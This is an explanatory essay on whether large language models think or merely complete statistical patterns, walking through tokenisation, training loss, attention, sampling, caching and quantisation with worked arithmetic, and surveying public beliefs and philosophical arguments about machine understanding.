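# Do AI language models think, or do they complete statistical patterns?

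## What is being asked, and what is a large language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes in text and calculates the probability of each word or piece of a word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating that calculation and adding one piece of text each time. The answers may contain working computer code or a mathematical proof, and people disagree about whether the model produces them by thinking or by completing statistical patterns found in human writing. The introduction to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, ties the dispute to practical decisions, such as what to trust AI with and how closely to supervise it.

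### Two descriptions of the same machine

The case that language models think starts from how hard it can be to predict text. Anyone can guess the word after "peanut butter and". It is harder to predict the last line of a physics solution, or what a character will say after being lied to, and understanding the physics or the lie helps a great deal. The blog post *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding “glorified autocomplete”* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton: "If you want to be really good, you have to understand what's being said." On this view, training a model to predict text forces it to develop understanding. Supporters can also point to answers that a model is unlikely to have copied. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the researcher Keyon Vafa describes asking a model how to stack a marble, an inflatable beach ball, a stove pot and grass. The model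 gets the order right, though its training text presumably never contained the question.

The opposing case starts from the text that models learn from, which is full of regularities that yield right answers without any grasp of the subject. David Leslie writes that LLMs "stitch together vectorized symbol strings based on the probabilities of their co-occurrence" ("vectorized" means turned into lists of numbers), a claim that Keller and Eisenmann (2026) quote and dispute in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Much of the evidence for the opposing case comes from models' failures. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which tests LLMs and people for flexible reasoning, lists several from earlier research: models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", and a small change of formatting can shift accuracy drastically even when the meaning stays the same. Someone who understood "A is B" could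 use that fact in both directions. What looks like reasoning may therefore be the retrieval of old responses by surface resemblance.

### Three questions in one

"Does a language model think?" combines three questions that need different kinds of answers. What does the model compute between input and output? How far do its abilities extend beyond the cases in its training? And what do "thinking" and "understanding" mean?

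*Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, compares two simple programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP searches a finite table of measurements and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. On an imagined test, LOOK-UP scores 83% and EQUATION 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance, while the measurements reflect it. The code shows what each program computes and which cases it can handle. For a fall of 3.5 seconds, EQUATION gives about 60 metres, while LOOK-UP has no answer unless its table includes a fall of that length. Two scientists could agree on all of this and still disagree about which program understands falling objects more deeply. One counts good test scores as understanding, or as part of it. The other treats scores as indirect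 evidence and cares about the program's internal structure. More measurements would not settle their disagreement, because it is about what the word "understanding" means.

People disagree about what language models do as well as what "thinking" means. Researchers study a model's computation by reading and altering the numbers inside it as it runs, and they test how far its abilities extend by inventing problems that its training text is unlikely to contain. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a careful sceptic who accepts that LLMs interpolate, meaning that they handle cases similar to their training examples, but doubts that they reliably extrapolate to cases with little or no support in the training data. Test results can mislead, because a model may succeed when the test questions have leaked into its training text, or fail for reasons unrelated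 to the ability being tested. Mitchell says on WBUR's *Brainwaves* that thinking is "not really a scientific term" and that people's notion of it has changed over time, often in response to AI. The field's founders in the 1950s and 1960s modelled thought on logical deduction, and programs built that way handled real problems badly.

Whether a model thinks is a separate question from whether it is conscious. Consciousness means subjective experience, or whether being the system feels like anything. Thinking, as the term is used here, is a kind of process, such as drawing a conclusion or working out a plan, and people may do much of it without awareness. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current LLMs are unlikely to be conscious, but they consider it an open question whether LLMs reason. By contrast, in a survey they cite, 67%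 of US adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT. Some philosophers link thinking to consciousness. Chen and colleagues mention the view that a certain depth of understanding requires conscious imagination, as when someone pictures the Sun as a bowling ball and the Earth as a peppercorn. They treat experience as an extra condition that a definition of understanding may include or leave out. Consciousness is relevant here only where a definition of thinking requires it.

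### Weights, tokens and the training loss

An LLM is a neural network, a design loosely inspired by the brain. It consists of layers of simple units, or "neurons". Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. With inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2, for example, the sum is 0.4. A large model has billions of weights, which researchers also call parameters. Engineers choose how to connect the layers, but training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the model answers.

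The network works on numbers, so a program first cuts the text into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of a common tokeniser that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which become 359, 71 and 66291. Tokens need not mean anything by themselves. The network outputs a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. After "To be or not to", most of the probability may go to "be". In Mitchell's example, "a bowl of oatmeal" is a likely continuation of "this morning for breakfast, I ate", and "a pile of children's blocks" is a very unlikely one.

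Training begins with pretraining on an enormous body of text, often trillions of words. Nobody has to label anything, since the text itself shows which token came next. At each position the training program looks up the probability p that the network gave to the token that really follows, and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −ln(p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.25 for the right token gives a loss of 1.39, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 1 gives 0. A probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Because of the logarithm, the losses on successive tokens add up to the loss on the whole sequence. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, it gives the pair a probability of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and −ln(0.125) is 2.08, the sum of 1.39 and 0.69. Lowering the total loss on a text therefore raises the probability that the model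 assigns to the whole text.

The program then works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. It moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If the slope is 2 and the step size is 0.0001, the weight drops by 0.0002. Training then continues with another batch of text and another round of tiny changes. This method is called stochastic gradient descent. "Gradient" refers to the list of slopes, and "stochastic" means that each step uses a random sample of the data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI, pretraining uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

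This procedure does not specify how the network should arrive at its probabilities. If the training text contains the line "17 × 24 = 408", the network lowers its loss by giving "408" a high probability after the equals sign. The loss is the same whether the weights store the whole line or carry out the multiplication, so finding out which of the two training has produced requires examining the trained network.

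### Post-training and reasoning models

Pretraining yields what developers call a base model. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions; given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions, as a worksheet would. Developers therefore add post-training, which draws on several sources of feedback:

- **Example answers.** People assemble prompts with good replies, and the network trains on those (supervised fine-tuning).
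- **Human preferences.** Raters compare or score the model's own replies, and training makes the preferred kind more probable (reinforcement learning from human feedback).
- **Checkable problems.** The model attempts mathematics problems with known answers, or programming tasks that come with tests. A program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more probable (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards).

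Reinforcement learning changes what the output probabilities mean. After pretraining, a probability of 0.3 for a token estimates how often human writers would continue the text with it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to increase reward rather than to match human text, so 0.3 becomes the model's tendency to produce the token. The network still outputs next-token probabilities, but it is no longer obvious what they predict.

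How deep this change goes is debatable. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) conjectured that next-word prediction shapes the basic nature of LLMs more than later tuning does, because the prediction phase lasts much longer. Developers have since begun to train reasoning models at scale, so the relative length of the phases needs to be rechecked for current systems.

A reasoning model is a language model with extra training to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark as night that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the extra training answered "sugar cube" and fluently defended it line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and settled on a coffee bean.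 Writing a chain of thought takes more computing time, and it can go wrong when the text is irrelevant or repetitive.

### Why "statistical" does not exclude "thinking"

"Statistical" can describe how a model got its weights, by fitting them to data, or the form of its output, a set of probabilities. "Thinking" describes a kind of process that may or may not happen when the model uses those weights to produce its output. A doctor who has learned partly from past cases might put the chance of appendicitis at 70% after thinking it through or by reading the number off a chart, so we can't tell whether she thought just because she gave a probability.

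Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistaken inference that a model cannot reason because it is pretrained to minimise error in predicting tokens and therefore only predicts tokens. The inference ignores post-training and treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares training to evolution. Selection for survival and reproduction produced the human brain, but a person adding up a column of figures carries the one without thinking about reproduction. *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a model's tokens to the ones and zeros that make up a digital picture, which can still show a red flower.

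Calling an LLM "just" a next-token predictor also raises the question of why the description should stop at tokens. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who calls it "an engineering fact" that next-token prediction is what an LLM does. They reply that, by the same standard, an LLM doesn't even predict tokens, but crunches numbers. If the training goal justifies describing the model in terms of tokens instead of numbers, then post-training for good answers should justify a still higher-level description. They add that a model trained on baseball and another trained on baking both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the first is good on 1970s pitchers and poor on whisking an egg. This argument is right but limited, because a sceptic can accept it and say that the first model learned the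 word patterns of baseball.

All these arguments answer an objection to the claim that language models think, but they don't give positive evidence for it. Evolution produced the ability to do arithmetic, but it also produced reflexes. Hinton makes the stronger claim that very good prediction requires understanding. But if enough shortcuts together predict nearly as well, training may produce those instead. The post that quotes Hinton also argues against his claim, starting from its writer's experience of doing "glorified autocomplete" through much of a research meeting.

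"Pattern" can be defined as loosely as "thinking". *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues against the sceptics but concedes that nearly everything a model does counts as pattern matching if patterns can be arbitrarily abstract. The claim that models complete patterns is therefore worth disputing only if it specifies which patterns. Experiments could refute the claim that models rely on concrete patterns, meaning which symbols follow or appear near which others.

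Human thinking may itself rely on patterns. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios. In one, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where the painting is now. The answer is still north, but people got such items right only 58% of the time, against 64% when the landmark was a distant one such as Milwaukee. Models tended to make mistakes on the same items. When the researchers disturbed neurons inside the models, those that responded to a scenario's specific content mattered most for the resemblance to people. The evidence about people is indirect, since nobody could run the same intervention on a human brain, and the strongest models matched people less well: DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% overall, while people scored 71%. But the result makes it harder to treat a content-sensitive mistake as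 proof that no thinking took place. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, accept neither rival description as it stands and argue that if LLMs think at all, they probably do so purely by association, in which case completing patterns would be their way of thinking.

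## How does a language model turn a prompt into an answer?

A language model calculates the probability of each possible next token through a long but fixed series of multiplications and additions on the text so far. A much simpler program then picks one token, adds it to the text and starts the calculation again.

Most current models use a design called the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for translation. One half of the network processed the source sentence and the other half produced the translation. Chatbots generally use only the half that produces text. The prompt "The capital of France is" is short enough to follow through all the steps.

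### From text to vectors

GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*. Its tokeniser splits the prompt into five tokens, "The", " capital", " of", " France" and " is", with each space included in the token that follows it. Each token has a number, such as 464 for "The" and 318 for " is". *Next token prediction with GPT* (2023) runs "The dog eats the apples." through the same tokeniser, and the second "the" gets the number 262 because its small letter and the space in front make it a different token. The numbers are only labels, and nothing about 464 and 262 indicates that they stand for the same word.

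The network therefore replaces each number with a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's embedding. It looks up the embedding in a table with one row per token, whose values are set during training along with the other weights. Embeddings had 512 entries in the 2017 transformer. They have 7,168 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At this stage, " capital" has the same vector in a sentence about France as in one about investment. Later steps adjust the vector to fit the context.

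The vectors also contain no information about word order. "The man bit the dog" and "The dog bit the man" would produce the same five vectors in a different order, and the next calculation compares vectors without regard to their positions. Vaswani and colleagues solved this by adding to each embedding a second vector made of sines and cosines computed from the token's position. Its first two entries are sin(position) and cos(position), so they are 0.84 and 0.54 at position 1, and 0.91 and −0.42 at position 2. Later entries follow slower waves, with cycles of up to about 63,000 positions. For any fixed number of steps, the same linear function turns each position's vector into the vector that many steps later. The researchers expected this to make it easy for the network to learn rules about relative distance, such as "two words back". They also tried learning the position vectors during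 training, which gave nearly identical results.

### Attention

So far, the vector at " is" contains only information about " is" and its position. The model can't use it to predict the next token well until it also contains information about France and capitals. Attention is the step that moves information between positions.

At each position the network multiplies the current vector by three matrices of weights, which yields three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at others. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the network copies over. In the formula, the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each key:

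Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

QKᵀ is a table of dot products. To get a dot product, one multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. The softmax function turns a list of scores z₁ to zₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Real queries and keys have dozens or hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the token " is" has the query (1, 0), and consider only two of the earlier tokens. " France" has the key (2, 0) and the value (1, 0), and " of" has the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 1).

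1. The dot products are 1×2 + 0×0 = 2 for " France" and 1×0 + 0×1 = 0 for " of".
2. Dividing by √2 gives 1.41 and 0.
3. The exponentials are 4.11 and 1, which add up to 5.11, so the attention weights are 4.11/5.11 ≈ 0.80 and 1/5.11 ≈ 0.20.
4. The output is 0.80 × (1, 0) + 0.20 × (0, 1) = (0.80, 0.20).

These attention weights are different from the weights learned during training. The network calculates them again for each text, so they could change if the prompt named another country.

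Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing with the number of entries in the vectors, d. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Large scores would push almost all the attention onto a single token and make the slopes that training relies on extremely small.

A single attention calculation produces one weighted average, which blends all the information it collects. Transformers therefore run several of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 entries, and a further matrix combined their outputs. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", one head can link "it" to "class". Another head might track subject-verb agreement.

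A language model also blocks attention to later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their attention weights exactly 0. The position of " France" can therefore use information from " capital", but not the reverse. During training, the network predicts the next token at every position at once, and without this mask it could copy each answer from the position to the right. Each head still compares every token with itself and all earlier tokens, which takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 comparisons for the five-token prompt and about 500 billion for a text of a million tokens.

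### Feed-forward layers and the running sum

The network adds the output of attention to the existing vector, so the old information stays available. If the vector at " is" was (0.2, 0.8) before, it is now (0.2 + 0.80, 0.8 + 0.20) = (1, 1). Every later step adds its output to this running sum, which researchers call the residual stream.

Next comes a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately:

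FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here x is the vector at one position, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of further weights that the network adds. In the 2017 model, W₁ turned the 512 entries into 2,048 intermediate numbers, "max" replaced the negative ones with 0, and W₂ turned the result back into 512 entries. Each intermediate number works like a conditional rule. The network adds a certain vector to the running sum only if x points far enough in a certain direction, and the amount it adds is proportional to the match.

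For example, x = (1, 1) might pass through two such rules. The first has incoming weights (1, 1), so its intermediate number is 1×1 + 1×1 = 2. If its outgoing weights are (0.5, 0), it contributes 2 × (0.5, 0) = (1, 0). The second has incoming weights (−1, 0), which gives −1. The "max" turns this into 0, so the rule contributes nothing. The running sum at " is" becomes (1, 1) + (1, 0) = (2, 1). Without the "max", the two multiplications would amount to multiplying by one matrix, and the network couldn't switch a contribution on for some inputs and off for others.

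Attention and the feed-forward network make up one layer. Teaching material from Calvin University describes attention as "mixing" across tokens and the feed-forward step as "mapping" one token at a time. The next layer repeats both steps with its own weights, starting from the vectors the first layer produced. The vector at " France" may by then contain something about " capital", and a head in the second layer can pass that combined information on to " is". This small example omits the rescaling that keeps the vectors' numbers in a manageable range at each step of a real network, and the matrix that combines the heads' outputs.

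### From scores to a word

After the last layer, the network needs only the vector at the final position to predict what follows the prompt. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives the last step as a formula:

P = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The vector h is the final running sum, and "norm" is the rescaling. W_U, the unembedding matrix, has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's row with the rescaled vector is that token's score, or logit.

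In the example, h is (2, 1). Suppose the vocabulary contains only three tokens, "Paris" with the row (2, 1), "Lyon" with (1, 0) and "blue" with (−1, 2). Without rescaling, their scores are 2×2 + 1×1 = 5, 2×1 + 1×0 = 2 and 2×(−1) + 1×2 = 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 156.8, gives probabilities of about 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, so a token that scores three points higher than another is always e³ ≈ 20 times as probable.

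*Generating text*, a chapter of an online book about building a language model, runs this same prompt through a small trained model with 20 layers and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, and gets a similar result. The model gives " Paris" a probability of about 98%. The top five tokens, including " the" and " also", together account for just over 99%, and the remaining 65,531 share less than 1%.

The network's calculation ends with these probabilities, and it is up to the surrounding program what to do with them. The program could always take the most probable token, and the same prompt would then always lead to the same text. Chatbots usually draw a token at random instead, in proportion to the probabilities, so that " Paris" would come up 98 times out of 100. A setting called temperature changes the odds. The program divides every score by the temperature T before applying softmax:

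| Token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 0.997 | 0.947 | 0.766 |
| Lyon | 2 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.171 |
| blue | 0 | below 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.063 |

A low temperature suits a question with one right answer, and a higher one suits a request for story ideas. Temperature affects how often the program picks a token other than the most probable one. At any temperature above 0, the tokens keep the same ranking by probability, so if a wrong token ranks first, changing the temperature won't move the right one ahead of it.

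An unlikely draw also changes what comes afterwards. In *Generating text*, drawing " also" leads to "The capital of France is also", and the probability then spreads over several continuations. If the next token is " the", the token " country" then gets 21%. This word makes sense for a capital city because the most probable token after it is "'s", as in "the country's".

### What carries over to the next token

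Once the program has drawn " Paris", it appends the token and runs the network on "The capital of France is Paris" to get the next one, perhaps a full stop. The program repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end of the answer or the text reaches a length limit. In the course notes *Prediction to Generation*, the loop is a few lines of code that compute the scores, select the highest, append that token and repeat this 20 times. The loop contains no draft or list of points, so if a model prepares later words in advance, it has to do so inside the network's vectors or in text it has already written.

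The weights stay the same throughout the answer and for every user of that version of the model. The queries, keys, values and running sums are activations, which depend on the text. The network could recompute all of them for each new token, but the mask on later tokens makes that unnecessary. The vectors at the first five positions can't depend on " Paris", so their keys and values are the same as in the previous round. The program keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache. For the sixth token, each head computes one new query, key and value, and compares the new query with all six keys.

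Two things carry over from one token to the next: the text and a cache of stored keys and values. The cache adds no information of its own, because the program could delete it and rebuild it from the text and the weights. But it lets later positions use results that the network computed at earlier positions, as well as the words themselves. The program passes on the number of the token it drew, whether that token had a probability of 98% or 2%, and discards the list of probabilities. In a chat, a model can refer back to an earlier message because the program includes that message in the text; the conversation doesn't change the weights.

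The cache takes up a lot of memory. A plain transformer with 61 layers that stores 7,168 numbers each for the keys and the values in every layer would need 2 × 61 × 7,168 ≈ 875,000 numbers per token. Developers have therefore modified the standard design. DeepSeek compresses the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into shared entries, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Pro's cache for a text of a million tokens is 10% of the size of its predecessor's. DeepSeek also saves caches to disk so requests that begin with the same text can reuse them.

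Kimi K3, another large model from 2026, uses full attention in only 24 of its 93 layers, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a memory of fixed size however long the text becomes. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) explains that for each new token, the layer looks up the value its memory associates with the token's key, compares it with the new value and writes the difference into the memory, while older content can fade. Such a layer carries forward something closer to a running summary than a complete record of the text.

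The program introduces chance when it draws a token. The network's own calculation contains no random step, so in principle the same text and weights always give the same probabilities. In practice the probabilities can vary slightly, because computers round their results, which makes the order of additions matter. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, since each addition rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. Chips split long sums among many processing units, and the split can depend on which other requests they are handling. DeepSeek's engineers wrote routines that always add in the same order, so that a token's result is identical to the last bit whatever other requests are processed with it. Without such routines, the differences are usually too small to notice, but when two tokens are almost tied, they can change which one is chosen, and the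 rest of the answer may then be completely different.

### The size of a current model

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers and 1.6 trillion weights, almost 13,000 times as many as the 124,439,808 in the smallest version of GPT-2. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights are open, meaning anyone can download them.

V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them, or about 3%, to process any one token. Like many large models, it has mixture-of-experts layers. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains that such a layer replaces the one feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called "experts", and a gating function sends each token to just a few of them. V4-Pro has 385 experts in every layer. One of them processes every token, and the gate selects 6 of the other 384. This saves computing time but makes the model harder to run, because engineers have to prevent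 some experts from becoming overloaded while others are idle.

In V4-Pro's first three layers, a fixed rule selects the experts from the token's number alone, so " capital" goes to the same ones whatever the text is about. For those layers at least, the word "expert" is misleading, because it suggests a specialist in a subject such as law or chemistry. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 weights, about 66 million in total, so the 385 experts in each of 61 layers have roughly 1.55 trillion weights altogether. Everything else in the model, including attention, has only a small share of the weights.

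### What the formulas leave open

The formulas would be the same if every weight were a random number. *Generating text* also shows an untrained network continuing "he" with "he" and then "bed". That network goes through the same kinds of steps as the trained network that answers " Paris", and the two differ only in their weights.

A model's design settles some questions. Millière and Buckner distinguish between what researchers can infer before training, from the model's architecture, training goal and data, and what they can learn only by studying the trained model. For example, mathematicians can prove that a transformer can't solve certain problems unless its architecture is modified or it produces its answer differently, such as by writing out intermediate steps. But these proofs don't explain how a particular model arrives at " Paris".

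Since every layer adds to the same vector, researchers can apply the unembedding matrix early, for instance after layer 10, and see which token would rank first if the calculation stopped there. *PatchLens* (2026) describes this technique, the logit lens, and notes that early layers often produce seemingly unrelated words, while later ones converge on the final answer. The result is only an approximation, because later layers may replace the token that ranks first at layer 10, and information the model uses later may never show up as a top-ranked token.

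The small example has the same gap. Its attention head put a weight of 0.80 on " France" and copied the value (1, 0). In a trained network, that vector might encode that the text is about a particular country, which later layers could combine with "capital" to find the city. Or it might merely raise the score of words that often appear near "France" in the training text. The arithmetic and the answer to this prompt would be the same in both cases.

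## Is an AI system binary code that runs research tasks?

Most people know what chatbots are for, but many have a mistaken idea of how they work. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults. Punya Mishra analysed the published data in *How do people think AI works* (2026) and found that 86% of respondents knew that chatbots write text and answer questions. The survey also asked what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt:

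| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on learned patterns | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

People who use chatbots regularly did no better, with 27% choosing the next-words answer and 44% the database. On another question, about how AI systems learn to write, 39% of all respondents said that the systems read huge amounts of text, 33% that programmers wrote down rules for writing, and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions.

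Mishra counts the next-words answer as correct. It is the best of the four for a model working by itself, because the network outputs a probability for each possible next token. But its wording favours one side of the dispute about thinking. Sceptics describe language models as guessing from patterns, and a respondent who shares Hinton's view that good prediction requires understanding had no better option. The 28% is therefore weak evidence of how many Americans think that chatbots understand anything. A quiz in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) offers a similar choice between predicting the next most likely word, copying text, using search engines and following strict rules. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, accepts "next-token predictor" as an accurate description of the mechanism but not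 a complete account of the system.

The database answer is wrong about the model but can be partly right about the product, because ChatGPT can search the web before it answers. The survey question did not distinguish the model from the software around it.

Later research asked different questions. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and about 33% disagreed. About 68% rejected the claim that an AI system with an internet connection never makes things up, so many people who picture a database may still expect errors. In *Where Information Comes From*, a study by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, interviewees in the US and India had no clear vocabulary for what chatbots do, so they used words for human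 activities, such as "thinking". Someone who says that a chatbot is thinking may therefore just lack a better word.

### What the zeros and ones stand for

A digital computer stores everything it works on as bits, units with two states, written as 0 and 1. The meaning of a group of bits depends on the format a program uses to read it.

Many language models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that uses 16 bits per number. In this format a weight of 0.15625 looks like this:

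0 01111100 0100000

The first bit gives the sign, and 0 means positive. The next eight bits are a whole number, 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 = 124. The format subtracts 127 from it, which leaves −3, and uses the result as a power of 2. The last seven bits stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Only the second of them is 1, so they give ¼, and the format adds 1:

(1 + ¼) × 2⁻³ = 1.25 × 0.125 = 0.15625

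A program that reads the same 16 bits as a whole number gets 8,192 + 4,096 + 2,048 + 1,024 + 512 + 32 = 15,904, while one that reads them as ASCII text gets the character ">" followed by a space. Nothing in the bits shows which reading is right.

The format also determines how much each bit matters, even though changing one bit is physically much the same as changing another. Changing the last bit from 0 to 1 raises the weight from 0.15625 to about 0.1572, which would hardly affect the model. Changing the second bit from 0 to 1 raises the weight to about 5 × 10³⁷, which would probably ruin the calculation.

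"Binary code" is also ambiguous, because "code" can mean a way of writing something down or a set of instructions. A model's weights are binary code only in the first sense. They are numbers stored in binary, which the processor uses when it executes instructions such as "multiply these two numbers".

### The same model with fewer bits

Engineers often shrink a trained model by storing each weight with fewer bits, a technique called quantisation. Four bits can form only 16 patterns. In one simple method, engineers choose a step size for a group of weights and record each weight as a whole number of steps. With a step of 0.05, the weight 0.15625 is 3.125 steps, which is rounded to 3 and stored as 0011. When the model runs, the program multiplies 3 by 0.05 and gets 0.15, which is 4% too low.

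GPT-3, a predecessor of the models in ChatGPT, has 175 billion weights, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). Quantising them from 16 bits each to 4 would shrink the file from 350 gigabytes to 87.5, plus a little for the step sizes. The smaller file also has different patterns of bits, yet the model usually gives similar answers.

One reason is that rounding errors partly cancel out. A unit in the network adds up thousands of products. If 10,000 products each contain an error of 0.01 and all the errors have the same sign, the sum is off by 100. If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, the typical error of the sum is only 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. But simple rounding to two bits still tends to damage a model badly, and engineers often keep sensitive weights at higher precision. Even milder rounding can change the output when two tokens are almost tied. So a model's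 behaviour depends on the approximate values of its weights, and many different sets of bits can encode values that are close enough.

The weights don't have to be stored in binary. Engineers have built experimental analog chips that store each weight as the conductance of a tiny component, which measures how easily current flows through it. If the input is a voltage, the current equals the voltage times the conductance, so the component multiplies the input by the weight. Currents that flow into the same wire add up. The unit in the first section had inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2. On an analog chip, voltages of 2 and 3 across conductances of 0.5 and 0.2 give currents of 1 and 0.6. Conductance can't be negative, so the chip sends the second current down a separate wire and subtracts it, which leaves 0.4, the same sum as before.

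Today's chatbots run on digital chips, and analog prototypes usually leave some steps to digital circuits. Still, anyone who thinks binary numbers prevent a model from thinking would have to accept that moving the same weights to analog hardware would remove that obstacle, even if the answers stayed the same.

### A short program and billions of weights

A third of the Searchlight respondents thought that programmers wrote rules for how AI writes. Programmers did write the software that runs a model, but a standard transformer needs only a few hundred lines. Five hundred lines of 40 characters take up about 20,000 bytes. GPT-3's weights, stored at 16 bits each, take up 350 billion bytes, 17.5 million times as much. Commercial software for running models is much longer, mainly because it has to divide the work among many chips and serve many users at once.

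Those 500 lines don't need to mention France or Paris, because the model's output about them depends on the weights. Models also improve with more weights, more training data and more computing power during training, rather than with longer code. *Words as Difference Makers* reports that the loss on next-token prediction depends on these three factors in an almost law-like way.

Both wrong answers about how AI learns to write contain some truth. People do write example replies for models to learn from in post-training, and companies do write rules, in the form of instructions and filters around the model. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 shows how training and rules can combine. According to Lin, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite the official app's answers on sensitive topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A programmer could delete those filters. But training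 also built refusals and party-line answers into the model's weights, so a copy without the filters is still partly censored.

Independent groups changed that behaviour by further training the published weights on factual answers to the suppressed questions. Others identified the weights most closely tied to censorship and removed them. Both methods reportedly reduced refusals while largely preserving the model's other abilities. If the model had been a script of prewritten responses, these groups could have found the offending lines and rewritten them.

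### Three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr argued that understanding a system that processes information requires descriptions at three levels. His own example was a cash register, and the same levels apply to a language model:

| Level | Question | Cash register | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it compute, and why? | The sum of the prices, because that is what the customer owes | A probability for each next token, because training rewarded good predictions and later good answers |
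| Algorithmic | Which representations and steps does it use? | Decimal digits, added column by column with carrying | Vectors and layer formulas, and whatever procedure the trained weights carry out with them |
| Implementation | Which physical parts carry out the steps? | Gears or transistors | Chips that store weights in 16, 8 or 4 bits |

"Binary code" describes the implementation, and "next-token prediction" describes the computational level. People who disagree about whether a model reasons or retrieves old responses mostly disagree about the algorithmic level, and neither phrase describes it. Chen and colleagues' two programs for falling objects use different algorithms, but both are binary code and can run on the same laptop. LOOK-UP searches a table, and EQUATION applies a formula.

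The levels influence one another. For example, limited memory on chips led DeepSeek to compress its models' keys and values, which changed the steps of the calculation. But knowing the hardware rarely reveals the procedure. Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand how birds fly by studying only feathers.

The claim that a binary machine cannot think usually rests on the mistaken assumption that a whole can't do what none of its parts can do. The argument is that a computer only switches bits, and switching bits is not thinking, so a computer cannot think. The same reasoning would show that brains cannot think, because each neuron only receives signals and either fires or stays silent, and firing is not thinking. Brains do think, so the assumption must be false.

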